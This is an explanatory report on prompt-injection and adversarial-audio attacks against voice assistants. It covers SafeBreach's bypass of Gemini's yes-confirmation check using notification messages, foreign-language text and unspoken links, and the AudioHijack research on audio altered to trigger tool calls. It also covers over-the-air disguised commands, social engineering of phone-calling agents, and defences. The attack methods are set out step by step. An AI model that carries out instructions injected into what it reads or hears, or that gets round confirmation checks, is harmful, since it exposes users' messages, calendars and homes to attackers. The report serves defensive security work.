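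Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Google had a separate model to detect malicious instructions, but it missed these because they seemed harmless. Users ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events, so a filter that judges only the wording has little basis for distinguishing an attack from a real request. A confirmation could have helped if it had shown the new event's full description and who would be able to see it. If Gemini had asked only whether to create an event, the user could not have known that the event contained a summary of private meetings.

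## Message notifications that obtained a spoken yes from Gemini's users

After the calendar attacks, Google made Gemini refuse actions that an injected instruction had postponed until the user's next reply. One of the researchers behind those attacks, Or Yair, found a way past this protection in Gemini's voice assistant on Android phones. His employer, SafeBreach, published the results in June 2026. A message sent to the user's phone could make Gemini ask a harmless question aloud while the record of the conversation contained a question about opening the windows. When the user said "yes", Gemini opened the windows.

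### From a text message into the conversation

The Utilities feature lets Gemini on Android set alarms, open apps and read the phone's notifications. Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* suggests requests such as "Read my messages". Gemini summarises long messages and can send replies, and with certain settings it does both while the phone is locked. Utilities is not available on iPhones or the web, so the attack affected only Android, as The Hacker News points out.

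When the user asks for new messages, the text of those messages enters Gemini's context, as the titles of calendar events did in the earlier attacks. SafeBreach lists WhatsApp, Slack, SMS, Signal, Instagram and Messenger among the possible routes. The attacker needs a way to message the user, such as a phone number, but does not need to install anything on the phone.

The simplest version of the attack did not require the user to say "yes". The injected text made Gemini announce a message nobody had sent. In Yair's example, Gemini reports a WhatsApp message from the user's manager, who wants some research documents uploaded to a shared folder. The attacker has to know the manager's name for this to work. In another version, Yair got Gemini to attribute the false message to the first real sender it found among the notifications. An attacker could send that text to many strangers without knowing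 any of their contacts.

Someone holding the phone can check such a claim by swiping down to the notifications. But Yair expects people to ask for their messages aloud mainly when they are not holding the phone, such as while driving. They then trust both the assistant and the person they hear it name.

### The safeguard that Yair inferred

To go beyond false messages, Yair first tried delayed tool invocation. He instructed Gemini to open the window once the user said "yes" or "thanks", but it refused every time. Gemini did open the window when the user directly asked it to, and when the injected text made it ask "Do you want to open the window?" and the user answered "yes".

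Yair deduced that Google had added a check before sensitive actions. The check probably compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output and allowed the action if "yes" made sense as an answer.

This would be a reasonable rule if Gemini's output were reliable evidence of what the user had agreed to. It stops a stray "thanks" from opening a window. But an attacker who can influence Gemini's output can also insert the question that the check requires. The remaining obstacle is the user, who would be surprised by a question about windows and would probably say no. Yair therefore needed the question to appear in the output without the user understanding it. He called this approach Fake Context Alignment, and carried it out in two ways, which he then combined:

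| Version | What the user heard | What "yes" meant to the user | What the system recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign language | Some words in Chinese, then "Is that all you needed me to do?" | That is all | A question in Chinese about opening the window, the English question and a "yes" |
| Silent link | An apology for an error, then "are you there?" | I am here | The apology, the English question, a link whose text asked about opening the window, and a "yes" |
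| Combined | An ordinary question in English | Whatever that question asked | The English question, a link with the Chinese question as its text, and a "yes" |

In the foreign-language version, Yair relied on the user to dismiss the Chinese words as a glitch. The silent link worked because Gemini's speech software didn't read the text of links aloud. The words appeared on the screen, but a driver who wasn't looking at the phone wouldn't have known they were there. In the combined version, even a user who glanced at the screen would have seen only a link in Chinese.

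### Why speech makes the deception easier

When Gemini asks a question aloud, it turns on the microphone for the answer. An attacker who can make it ask questions can therefore get several replies from the user, which is useful for an attack that takes more than one step. A user also tends to answer a strange question in a spoken conversation, where it is harder to ignore than in a typed one.

The silent link also depended on a difference between Gemini's written and spoken output. Speech software has to leave out text that makes no sense aloud, such as web addresses, to be bearable to listen to. A safety check based on the written text will then treat unspoken words as if the user had received them. SafeBreach advises developers to track every channel between the assistant and the user, including output that the user does not perceive.

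Listeners also have little to help them judge where a sentence came from. On a screen, a system message can have its own window. *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2022) raised this problem with Amazon's Alexa, where speech blurs the boundary between what the platform says and what outside companies have written for the features they add. In Yair's attack, Gemini read out real messages, false messages and its own questions in the same conversation.

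### Windows, video calls and a false name

With the combined version, Yair regained most of what the calendar attacks had achieved, including control of windows, boilers and lights. He also got the phone to join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the user, but this took an extra step because Google now let Gemini open only web addresses that Safe Browsing, its service for rating websites, listed as safe. Gemini also seemed to refuse safe addresses with extra parameters at the end, which attackers can use to carry stolen data.

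In Yair's video, Gemini opened an address on the safe list and followed its redirect to Zoom without asking. The address was SafeBreach's own, but the company's website did not redirect to Zoom. Yair had set the test phone to connect to his own server instead, which sent the redirect. The video does not show that an attacker could get a suitable address onto the safe list. Yair bases that claim on his observation that most sites are rated safe after serving harmless pages for a while.

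Two further results could outlast the conversation:

- Gemini saved a false fact to its long-term memory, namely that the user's name was Danny. Nassi and colleagues had not managed this with calendar invitations, although Rehberger had done it with a document.
- Gemini scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m.

Because the memory is tied to the user's Google account, the false name would carry over to their tablet, computer or smart speaker. The daily task may be more serious, because each reading would bring new messages into Gemini's context, so the attacker could send further instructions without waiting for the user to ask for messages.

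### How strong the evidence is

Yair reported the attack to Google on August 17, 2025. On November 14, Google confirmed that it had stopped the attack by improving its content classifier, a model that checks incoming text for malicious instructions. Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not have to update anything. SafeBreach published the details on June 3, 2026. Users who still want to keep messages away from Gemini can disconnect Utilities or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications.

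The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims. Jungco (2026), in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*, attributes that statement to SafeBreach, which cannot see the messages that Gemini reads to other people. A search of Google's own records would be better evidence. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* nevertheless classifies the case as an "AI Incident" because researchers had exploited the flaw in demonstrations. The text giving this reason is marked as AI-generated. Anyone who estimates real harm by counting such entries will include these demonstrations.

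SafeBreach's videos show Gemini announcing false messages, opening a window, starting a video call and saving the wrong name. Why the attacks worked is less certain, because Yair could only observe how Gemini responded to different inputs. The pattern he saw could come from a separate program that compares the "yes" with the question, or from a model that Google had trained to act only when the conversation contains a clear request. Google (2025) described a system that asks users to confirm risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event, but that description predates the attack and does not mention comparing the user's answer with the question.

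The repair depends on whether a separate program or the model itself makes the judgement. Google could change a separate program so that it considers only the words spoken aloud. If the model makes the judgement, the attacker's text is also in its input.

Yair also had to guess how users would behave, because he did not test whether people who hear their assistant speak a sentence of Chinese go on to say "yes" to the next question. Some would surely stop and ask what it meant, which is a reason to take the silent version more seriously. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) lends some support to his general expectation, citing research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised assistant was deceiving them.

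SafeBreach is a security company, and its report ends by inviting readers to talk to its experts. The report describes notification attacks as reliable and capable of reaching millions of people, but the only rate it gives is for the older method, which always failed. Google acknowledged the flaws and gave them high priority, which makes the findings hard to dismiss as marketing, but its response doesn't show how often the attack would have succeeded.

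The repair uses a classifier that is meant to stop the malicious message from reaching Gemini. SafeBreach reports no change to how Gemini matches a "yes" to a question. If that matching is unchanged, a message that gets past the classifier could use the same trick. Miggo's calendar attack got past a detector of this kind.

### What a sound spoken confirmation would need

Companies already rely on spoken approval for important tasks. *Voice Agents* describes Yuma Voice AI, a customer-service product that asks callers to confirm aloud before it changes an address, cancels an order or issues a refund. The vendor documents this procedure, but nobody has independently measured how often the approvals are valid.

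In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) say an approval must meet two conditions to protect the user. An attacker who controls the assistant must be unable to produce it, and it must apply to exactly the action that follows. They base the second condition on a European rule for online payments that makes the code a customer enters valid only for the amount and payee shown. A "yes" in the assistant's own conversation meets neither condition, because the assistant words the question and the answer is not tied to any particular action.

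The remedy is to let ordinary software ask for the user's approval. When the model requests a sensitive action, the software stores the request without carrying it out. It then shows the user a description written from the stored details, such as the recipient and the amount. If the user approves, the software carries out only the stored request. The approval expires and works only once.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an assistant that is asked to email a report to the user's boss and secretly adds a blind copy to the attacker. They asked 15 language models to approve or refuse the email. All 15 approved it when they saw the assistant's own description, which left out the copy, and refused it when they saw a description generated from the email itself. Across a wider set of attacks, the generated descriptions raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models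 also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design in a web browser that an assistant operates for the user. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any confirmation and 72% of the time with an ordinary one that repeated the page's button label. None succeeded when the confirmation was a card built from the real action, and the assistant completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The browser also rechecked the recipient and amount just before sending, in case the page had changed them after the user approved.

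Neither experiment involved human approvers. Irshad and colleagues simulated a user who refused everything the card marked as high-risk, so their result shows that the software caught every attack, but not that a distracted person would have. The 72% still shows that asking for approval did very little when the attacker could influence the description.

Both designs use a screen, and some of their features are hard to adapt to speech. If Gemini followed the basic procedure, a "yes" would count only as an answer to a question from the confirmation software about an action already on hold. The Chinese question would then have had no effect, because it was only text from the model. The software would also need to make sure the user could hear and understand the whole question, and keep a record of what the loudspeaker played rather than what the model wrote.

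Some of the remaining requirements appear in earlier research on Alexa. Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, asked eight experts how a voice assistant should obtain consent to share personal data. The experts agreed that the request should be easy to tell apart from the speech of outside companies, for example by using a different voice, and that the user should have to give a clear affirmative answer. They also wanted people to be able to withdraw consent by voice.

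A separate voice would be useful for confirmations too. Kodathala and colleagues put the assistant's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, which a spoken confirmation can't do. If the confirmation has to include words that an outsider may have written, such as an event title, one voice could read those words and another could read the rest.

The wording of the answer matters because "yes" fits so many questions. Alexa asks users to say "I approve" before it shares their data, and few people would use that phrase to say they are still there. In Amazon's sample conversation, however, a plain "yes" books a $15 taxi a moment later. An assistant could also ask the user to name the action, as in "open the window". Either approach makes accidental approval less likely, but a recording or another person in the room could still say the required words.

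Alexa gave users eight seconds to respond, which Seymour and colleagues consider a form of pressure. When an assistant asks for confirmation, it should treat silence as a refusal, let the user ask for the details again, and wait until the user has finished answering. Someone who says "yes" may be about to add "but not tonight", and *Voice Agents* warns that models that plan while the user is still talking may have an action ready too early.

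Speech works for confirming an action that fits in a sentence, such as opening one window or calling one restaurant. For a recurring task, the user must also hear that it will run every day and how to stop it. An email with several recipients and an attachment is probably too much to check by ear, and a driver cannot safely read it either. The assistant could save it as a draft until the user has stopped driving. That check may not need a second device. In Kodathala and colleagues' experiments, approval on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over approval on a trusted display on the machine running the assistant.

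Announcing actions after they happen can help with mistakes that get through. In *Morae* (2025), people tried an assistant that gave audio feedback at every step and announced when it had finished. They rated their awareness of its actions at an average of 6.20, against 4.90 for OpenAI's Operator and 3.50 for TaxyAI. These assistants were not under attack, so for security the announcement would have to come from the software that ran the action rather than from the assistant. Announcements are also more useful when the user can reverse the action, such as by closing a window that has opened. Once an email has gone out, the user can usually only warn the recipient.

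Even a well-designed confirmation can fail if requests come too often. When a compromised assistant flooded a simulated user with requests, it obtained approval for a harmful action between 45% and 60% of the time, despite Kodathala and colleagues' safeguards. No confirmation would have prevented the false message from the manager, because Gemini only had to read the user's notifications, as the user had asked, and the user would then have uploaded the documents themselves.

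## Instructions hidden in ordinary recordings: the AudioHijack experiments

The messages that misled Gemini contained words, so a suspicious user could have read them and a classifier could have flagged them. Chen and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need words. Their method, AudioHijack, creates adversarial audio by making small, calculated changes to an ordinary recording, such as a song or part of a meeting. The altered recording should still sound like the original to a person, but an audio-language model that processes it may download a file or email the user's calendar to a stranger.

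### What the attacker controls

In these experiments, the user gives an assistant a recording and asks, for example, for a transcript or the name of a song. The attacker has already altered the recording but, as in other indirect attacks, cannot see or change the request.

The attacker needs to know the target model's design and its weights, the numbers set during training. Many companies publish the weights of their audio models for anyone to download, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

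An altered recording could arrive as an upload, through an online meeting, or in a voice message that OpenClaw fetches on its own. OpenClaw is an assistant that people run themselves and connect to WhatsApp or Slack.

Chen and colleagues state the attacker's goal as a search with a constraint. If x is the original recording, x′ the altered one, c the user's request and M the model, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

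Behaviour(M(x′, c)) = B, subject to Similarity(x′, x) > δ

Here B is a behaviour the attacker has chosen in advance, such as sending an email, and δ is the lowest acceptable similarity to the original sound. The same x′ has to work for any request, which is much harder than fooling a model about one known question.

### Steering the model through its own reply

The simplest attack is to mix a spoken command into the recording, but the user could hear it, and some audio models do not follow spoken instructions. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) found in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* that spoken commands did not work on the open model PandaGPT. They instead altered the sound until the model's reply contained a sentence they had chosen. A chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context, so once PandaGPT had said it would follow an instruction,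 it tended to do so for the rest of the conversation. One altered recording made it output a phishing message, and another made it mention Italy in its answers.

This was a proof of concept. Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave a few examples without success rates, the user's first question was always a request to describe the sound, and they set no limit on how much they changed the recording. (One of them, Ben Nassi, later worked on the calendar attacks against Gemini.)

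AudioHijack also works by getting the model to produce a target reply. In the calendar attack, this is a sentence in which the assistant agrees to look up the next few days' events and email them to a certain address. Once the model has produced that sentence, it usually calls the tools. To find a recording that produces this reply, a program changes the sound slightly, measures how much more likely the reply has become, and uses the result to choose the next change. Chen and colleagues had to solve three problems to make this work.

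The first problem is that some audio models turn sound into tokens by matching each short stretch to the nearest entry in a fixed list. A slight change to the sound usually leaves the nearest entry the same, so the program cannot measure whether the change helped. The researchers therefore calculated each step as if the model received a blend of many entries, which shifts smoothly when the sound changes. The model itself still receives ordinary tokens.

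The user's request is another difficulty. When a language model produces a word, it gives some parts of its context more weight than others, which is called attention. In failed attacks, the request had drawn the model's attention away from the altered sound. Chen and colleagues therefore prepared each clip with 100 different requests and favoured changes that drew more attention to the sound. On Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral, clips prepared with a single request succeeded on 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Clips prepared with many requests always succeeded on more than 77%. Favouring attention added at most 14 percentage points to the success rate of these clips, so the variety of requests seems to matter more.

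Finally, the attacker has to hide the changes to the recording. Earlier methods added a faint signal that often sounded like electronic noise. Chen and colleagues instead filter the recording so that the changes resemble room echo. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, their speech clips scored 3.16, while the better of two noise-adding methods scored 2.23.

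The researchers call the result imperceptible, but they did not test the clips on human listeners. They also compared each clip with a copy of the original that had natural echo added, rather than with the original. Someone who knows the original might notice that the altered version sounds as if it was recorded in a different room. Most victims would have nothing to compare it with, and echo in a recording is not suspicious.

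### Results on 13 open models

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models with published weights and between 2 and 9 billion parameters, which makes them much smaller than the leading commercial models. They tried to induce six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming that the recording is empty or that the model cannot hear
- refusing a harmless request
- stating something false
- giving the user a phishing link
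- taking on a different persona
- using tools without permission

For each target reply, the researchers altered a 15-second clip and tested it on 100 requests they had not used to prepare it. This came to 13,000 trials, not counting tool use. They used three commercial language models to judge whether the replies showed the intended behaviour. For tool use, an attack counted only if the model under attack called the right tool with the right details.

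Average success ranged from 79% to 96%. Both ends of this range come from the tool tests, which only three of the models could take:

| Action | Form of the target reply | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Tool call | 99% | 92% | 96% | 96% |
| Web search | Sentence | 100% | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| File download | Tool call | 100% | 83% | 95% | 93% |
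| File download | Sentence | 86% | 78% | 89% | 84% |
| Calendar, then email | Sentence | 95% | 83% | 59% | 79% |

The last attack is the most worrying for someone whose assistant manages a calendar. The model looks up the events and then writes them into an email, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the calendar.

Voxtral-Mini's 59% is the lowest figure in the table because the model often requested confirmation from the user before sending the email. It produced the attacker's target reply in 89% of trials, so these requests prevented much of the harm after the injection had worked. But the model requested confirmation only some of the time, whereas separate software could have required approval for every email.

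SpeechGPT was the only model that resisted most attacks, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its list of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in two similar models, which gives an attacker only coarse control over what the model receives. A short list is unlikely to be widely adopted as a defence, since it presumably also makes the model worse at understanding sound.

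Meetings last longer than 15 seconds, so the researchers also tested longer recordings with only one stretch altered, using Gemma-3n, a small Google model. Altering 15 seconds worked 97% of the time in a one-minute recording but only 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%. These attacks only tried to make the model say it could not hear, so the figures do not show that an attacker could trigger a calendar theft from the middle of a long meeting.

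Preparing a clip for the one-minute recording took 32 minutes on two graphics processors. The attacker can then reuse the clip against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

### Tests on services from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then attacked three models that Microsoft and Mistral offer as online services. They prepared the clips on published models and sent the files to the services. Tool misuse succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, 65% on Mistral's Voxtral-Mini and 41% on its larger Voxtral-Small.

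These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the researchers sent only clips that had already succeeded on a local model, 50 for each kind of misbehaviour. Unselected clips would have succeeded less often. But a real attacker would also test clips locally and discard the failures, so the rates are a reasonable estimate of what a prepared attacker could expect.

The Voxtral-Small result is the most informative about attacks on models whose weights the attacker does not have. Chen and colleagues tested Voxtral-Small with clips made for the smaller Voxtral-Mini, which has the same audio encoder (the component that turns sound into numerical features) but a different language model. The clips made Voxtral-Small refuse harmless requests 65% of the time but deliver a phishing link only 14% of the time. The link has to be exactly right, whereas many different responses count as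 a refusal. The researchers acknowledge that the attacks still do not transfer well enough between models, especially between model families.

The researchers call the three services production-grade voice agents, but they defined the tools themselves and sent the audio as files. They did not test a phone, a smart speaker or an assistant connected to a real person's accounts. Microsoft made a similar point to IEEE Spectrum, whose article appears in AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026). Its spokesperson said the study tested direct interactions with the model, whereas developers can add further protections to their applications. This is true, but Microsoft did not say which protections would have stopped the attack. Mistral did not comment.

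### Models whose weights are secret

AudioHijack cannot be used directly against GPT or Gemini models because OpenAI and Google do not publish their weights. Meng Chen, the lead author, told IEEE Spectrum that such models are much harder to attack but often contain open-source parts, such as audio encoders, which an attacker could target. The team is investigating this.

The Voxtral-Small result gives Chen's suggestion some support, since a shared encoder was enough for 41% success. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, also report high success rates against the open model Qwen2-Audio without using its language model. Their alteration works across different recordings and speakers. But Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, object that the attack changes signals inside the victim's model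 while it runs, which someone who can only send a file cannot do. If they are right, the attack is weak evidence for Chen's suggestion.

Attackers can also mislead closed models with ordinary synthetic speech. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models misleading questions about sounds that were not in a recording, and inserted speech describing events that had not happened. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 95% of the time on the open model Audio Flamingo 3. A listener could hear the inserted speech, and the attacks produced false answers rather than actions, but a false answer could still cause harm if the user acts on it.

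### Compression

Most recordings go through lossy compression before they reach an assistant. Messaging apps and internet calls often use Opus, and music services use MP3 or AAC. These formats save space by discarding details that people barely hear, which might include the attacker's changes. Eugene Bagdasarian, the first author of the 2023 proof of concept (where his name is spelled differently), told IEEE Spectrum that compression and other processing could weaken attacks like AudioHijack in practice.

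Roh and colleagues tested whether an attacker can get around this. They used a neural audio codec, a compression program based on a neural network, and changed its compact representation of the recording rather than changing the sound wave directly. The codec keeps what matters most to the sound, so changes to its representation tend to end up in parts of the signal that other formats also keep. About 88% of the energy of their changes was below 4,000 hertz, where compression preserves the most detail.

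While preparing the attack, the researchers also tried it with different levels of Opus compression. The model then produced the attacker's text in 85.5% of cases at moderate levels, compared with at most 26% for a similarly prepared attack on the sound wave. Without further preparation, the altered clips succeeded in up to 100% of cases with MP3 compression and up to 84% with AAC.

Developers therefore cannot rely on compression as a defence. But Roh and colleagues still needed the target model's weights, and they counted an attack as successful when the reply contained certain words, such as a bank assistant's confirmation of a transfer, rather than when a tool ran. They did not test AudioHijack's imitation of echo, so how well Chen's clips survive compression is unknown.

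### Playing the sound through the air

If adversarial audio works through a loudspeaker, an attacker could reach an assistant without getting its user to open a file. But the loudspeaker, room and microphone all distort the sound, and the attacker's small, calculated changes can easily get lost.

Early attacks on speech recognition suggest that this obstacle may be temporary. According to Communications of the ACM, one well-known kind of adversarial audio at first worked only as a digital file, because distortion from amplifiers and microphones made it fail. In 2018, a system called CommanderSong hid commands for speech recognisers in popular songs played over the air.

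*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 spoken sentences, played through a loudspeaker and recorded on smartphones. A speech recogniser got 7% of the words wrong in the normal versions and 78% in the altered ones. The alterations evidently still worked after playback and recording, but making a recogniser produce errors is much easier than making an assistant produce a particular sentence.

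Most attacks on audio-language models have so far been digital. Roh and colleagues list five earlier ones, all delivered as files. Chen told IEEE Spectrum that his team had since injected altered sound into a live voice chat in real time. The team has not published this work, so it is unclear which assistants they attacked, how often they succeeded and whether the sound went through a loudspeaker. The answers also matter for assistants that make phone calls, because they have to listen to whoever picks up.

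The most detailed tests through the air use disguised speech rather than AudioHijack's method. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played commands while a user was talking to an assistant, without needing to know the model's weights. The ten disguises included ultrasound (as in the earlier attacks on Siri and Alexa), distorted speech, whispering, unfamiliar dialects and foreign languages. An opening phrase that imitated a system notice encouraged the model to treat the command as a new task.

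In a first experiment with mixed audio files and simulated tools, the commands succeeded 69% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 50% on GPT-4o's audio model, averaged over all ten disguises. Success rates varied widely by disguise. On Gemini 3 Pro, foreign-language commands succeeded 90.5% of the time and whispered ones 16%.

The lowest average was 27%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but this model carried out only 42% of requests even without an attack. It may have ignored the attacker mostly because it was bad at following instructions. Gemini 3 Pro did what the user wanted 93% of the time without an attack and 41% of the time under attack, so many users would at least have noticed that their request had not been carried out.

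The tests with real loudspeakers were smaller. From half a metre away, the average success rate was 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device and 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands were tested once on each of three unnamed models at four distances between 2 and 5 metres, and they worked in 10 of the 12 tests. Liu and colleagues describe these as individual cases rather than reliable rates.

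They also attacked a phone with ByteDance's Doubao assistant while 20 volunteers from their laboratory used it. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time and the volunteers rarely noticed them, though they tended to notice distorted speech. When the command was in an unfamiliar dialect, the volunteers might hear a voice but did not understand it. In a busy café, that may be almost as useful to an attacker as going unnoticed. In a separate demonstration in a noisy office, the phone texted the attacker a link to the user's live location.

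This shows that an attacker can take over a commercial assistant with sound sent through the air, even while its user is speaking. The attacker still has to get close, and the ultrasonic version needs the same kind of laboratory equipment as the earlier ultrasound attacks. An altered song could reach many people at once without special equipment or an attacker nearby, if it worked through the air as well as these commands do. Nobody has published a test of AudioHijack's clips played through the air.

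### Warnings and checks that the model carries out itself

Chen and colleagues first tried defences borrowed from text. They added a warning to the model's instructions, with an example of a normal conversation and one of an attack. For most kinds of misbehaviour, this lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points.

The AudioHijack researchers also asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of normal replies. It was better at detecting blatant misbehaviour than false claims that the assistant could not hear or help, because an assistant might say those things without being attacked.

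Seth and colleagues got a better result with training. They prepared 120,000 questions and answers to teach models to rely on what is actually in a recording, and the training reduced the success of their attacks by up to 49%. But those attacks used misleading questions and audible speech, so the training may not help against sound tuned to a particular model.

### Looking for signs of tampering

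Another approach is to damage the recording slightly and see whether the model's output changes. Adversarial audio is often fragile, so a small disturbance should affect it more than it affects normal sound. When Chen and colleagues hid some of the audio tokens from the model, the best setting still had an equal error rate of 21%, too high for routine use. Filtering or resampling worked even less well, probably because neither removes the imitated echo.

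AudioHijack draws the model's attention towards the altered sound. The researchers' most successful defence was a simple classifier trained to detect the unusual balance of attention this creates between the recording and the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

The researchers then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. They prepared clips that drew less attention, and the detector caught only 69% of them. These clips were also less effective, but by no more than 10 percentage points.

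False alarms could be a problem even without adaptive attackers. If the test had equal numbers of normal and altered clips, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the normal ones. If one in 10,000 recordings were malicious, there would be about 200 false alarms for every real attack, so an assistant could not simply refuse every flagged recording. A milder response would be to turn off tools until the user approves an action. The detector also needs access to the model's internal workings. Developers who rent a model over the internet usually lack this access, so the provider would have to run the detector.

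Liu and colleagues built CADV, a defence against commands spoken over the user's voice. It separates the sound into two tracks, compares the voices, and blocks the request if the second track comes from someone else and contains meaningful words. It needs no advance recording of the user's voice. CADV cut the success rate of one ultrasonic attack from 71% to 2%, but another still worked 34% of the time, and foreign-language commands worked 29% of the time. False alarms were rare on a bus or in a park but rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room, where other people are expected to talk.

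CADV would probably not detect AudioHijack, which adds no second voice. It spreads its changes through the original recording as echo, so there may be nothing meaningful for CADV to separate.

### Limiting what a recording can set off

All these defences try to recognise bad audio. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants built on audio models, points out that hearing a sound correctly does not establish where it came from or whether it has any authority. The survey lists the question of who may give instructions among the field's unsolved problems.

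Developers can partly avoid that question by restricting tools, in line with Meta's rule. A model transcribing a recording does not need an email tool, and without one, the attacker's clip cannot make it email the calendar to anyone.

A second model that does have tools would still have to treat the transcript as untrusted input, even though it came from the user's own assistant. AudioHijack puts the attacker's instruction into the first model's written reply, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that a model may follow such an instruction later in the conversation. If the software passes that reply to the second model, the instruction hidden in the sound becomes an ordinary text injection.

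## Assistants that make phone calls

An assistant that makes phone calls has to listen to whoever answers and reply within a second or two. A developer can remove the email tool from a model that only transcribes recordings, but a model that books appointments by phone has to talk to strangers. Several companies began offering American consumers this service in the autumn of 2026.

### What the companies offer

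In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants and booked tables in a convincingly human voice. The demonstration stunned the audience at Google's developer conference, according to PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you*. Google later used some of the same technology in its search engine. People who search for a nearby oil change or manicure can have Google call the businesses and ask about prices and availability, according to PhoneArena's *This new Google experiment uses AI to save you a phone call*.

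Google's newer feature, Call for Me, can also make changes on the user's behalf. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the examples of adding a pizza to an order, reserving a patio seat and rescheduling an appointment. Gemini dials, navigates the phone menu, waits on hold and talks to the person who answers. The user can follow a live transcript and take over at any point. Google launched the feature on September 24, 2026, for paying Gemini subscribers in the United States with a Pixel 11 phone, and extended it to the Pixel 10 in November.

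Meta's Muse, a personal assistant that also sends email and shops for its users, has a similar feature that can call restaurants, insurers and cable companies. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta tested the feature from September and opened it to all paying US subscribers in November, at $20 a month or more. *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) describes a rival assistant from Instinct, a startup that investors valued at $10 billion in September. This assistant has its own phone and computer, and can coordinate plans with other users' assistants.

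Google's restrictions are the most detailed, and Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*, lists them:

| Assistant | Whom it may call | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Call for Me | Businesses that have not opted out | No emergency calls, political messages or unsolicited telemarketing; no calls on behalf of a business, government agency or police force; no payments or sensitive health information |
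| Meta's Muse | US businesses | Paid subscription |
| Instinct | Businesses | Calls come from the assistant's own phone |
| Grok Bot | US businesses, and individuals who have consented | |

Google may soon let Gemini call individuals as well as businesses. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck, 2026) reports signs that Gemini will be able to call a user's friends and family to pass on information or ask questions.

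Limiting an assistant to calling businesses spares private individuals unwanted calls but does less to protect the user. The assistant still has to find the right number, and a scammer who posts a false number for a dental practice online could answer the call and pose as the practice.

### Moving a dentist's appointment

Suppose a user has a check-up on Tuesday at 10:00 and asks Gemini to move it to Thursday or Friday afternoon. To make the call, Gemini needs the practice's number, the user's name, the time of the existing appointment and the times when the user is free. If it gets those free times from the calendar, the user's other appointments may also enter its context.

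When the receptionist answers, Gemini introduces itself as an AI calling for the user and says it is recording the call. The receptionist asks for a date of birth to find the patient's record. According to Chen's article, Gemini can give out personal details the user has approved, such as a name or a booking reference. If the user has not approved the date of birth, Gemini should ask the user, or the user can take over the call. The receptionist may then ask whether the tooth still hurts, a routine question whose answer could count as sensitive health information. Google wants users to provide such information themselves.

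The receptionist offers Thursday at 3:30 and Gemini accepts. The practice's schedule is now correct, but the user's calendar still shows Tuesday. Either the user corrects it after reading the transcript, or an assistant with access to the calendar does. If the assistant does, a stranger's spoken words determine what goes into the calendar. If it misheard the time, the user would miss the appointment. If it also saved a remark such as "use this new number next time" in the calendar entry, it could read the remark weeks later as if it were the user's own note.

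### Persuasion over the phone

Everything the other person on a call says is untrusted input. Unlike an email or a calendar invitation, it arrives during a conversation, so an attacker can hear how the assistant responds and try something else. The attacker also doesn't need hidden sounds or disguised text, because questions and requests are a normal part of a phone call.

Social engineering is manipulating someone into giving up information or money. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) names four psychological principles behind it: authority, urgency, commitment and social proof (the influence of what others do). A fake receptionist could use all four on a call with an assistant about a dental appointment, by claiming that the insurer requires a home address, that the last free slot is about to be taken, that the assistant has already agreed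 to confirm the patient's details, and that other patients' assistants have all done so.

According to the paper, earlier security tests of AI agents mostly measured whether the agents carried out harmful instructions or resisted injected ones, rather than whether someone could manipulate them in conversation. The paper's test uses conversations of several turns and measures the agent's tool calls and the money it loses, instead of judging what it writes. This suits phone calls well, since an assistant can sound cautious and still agree to something harmful.

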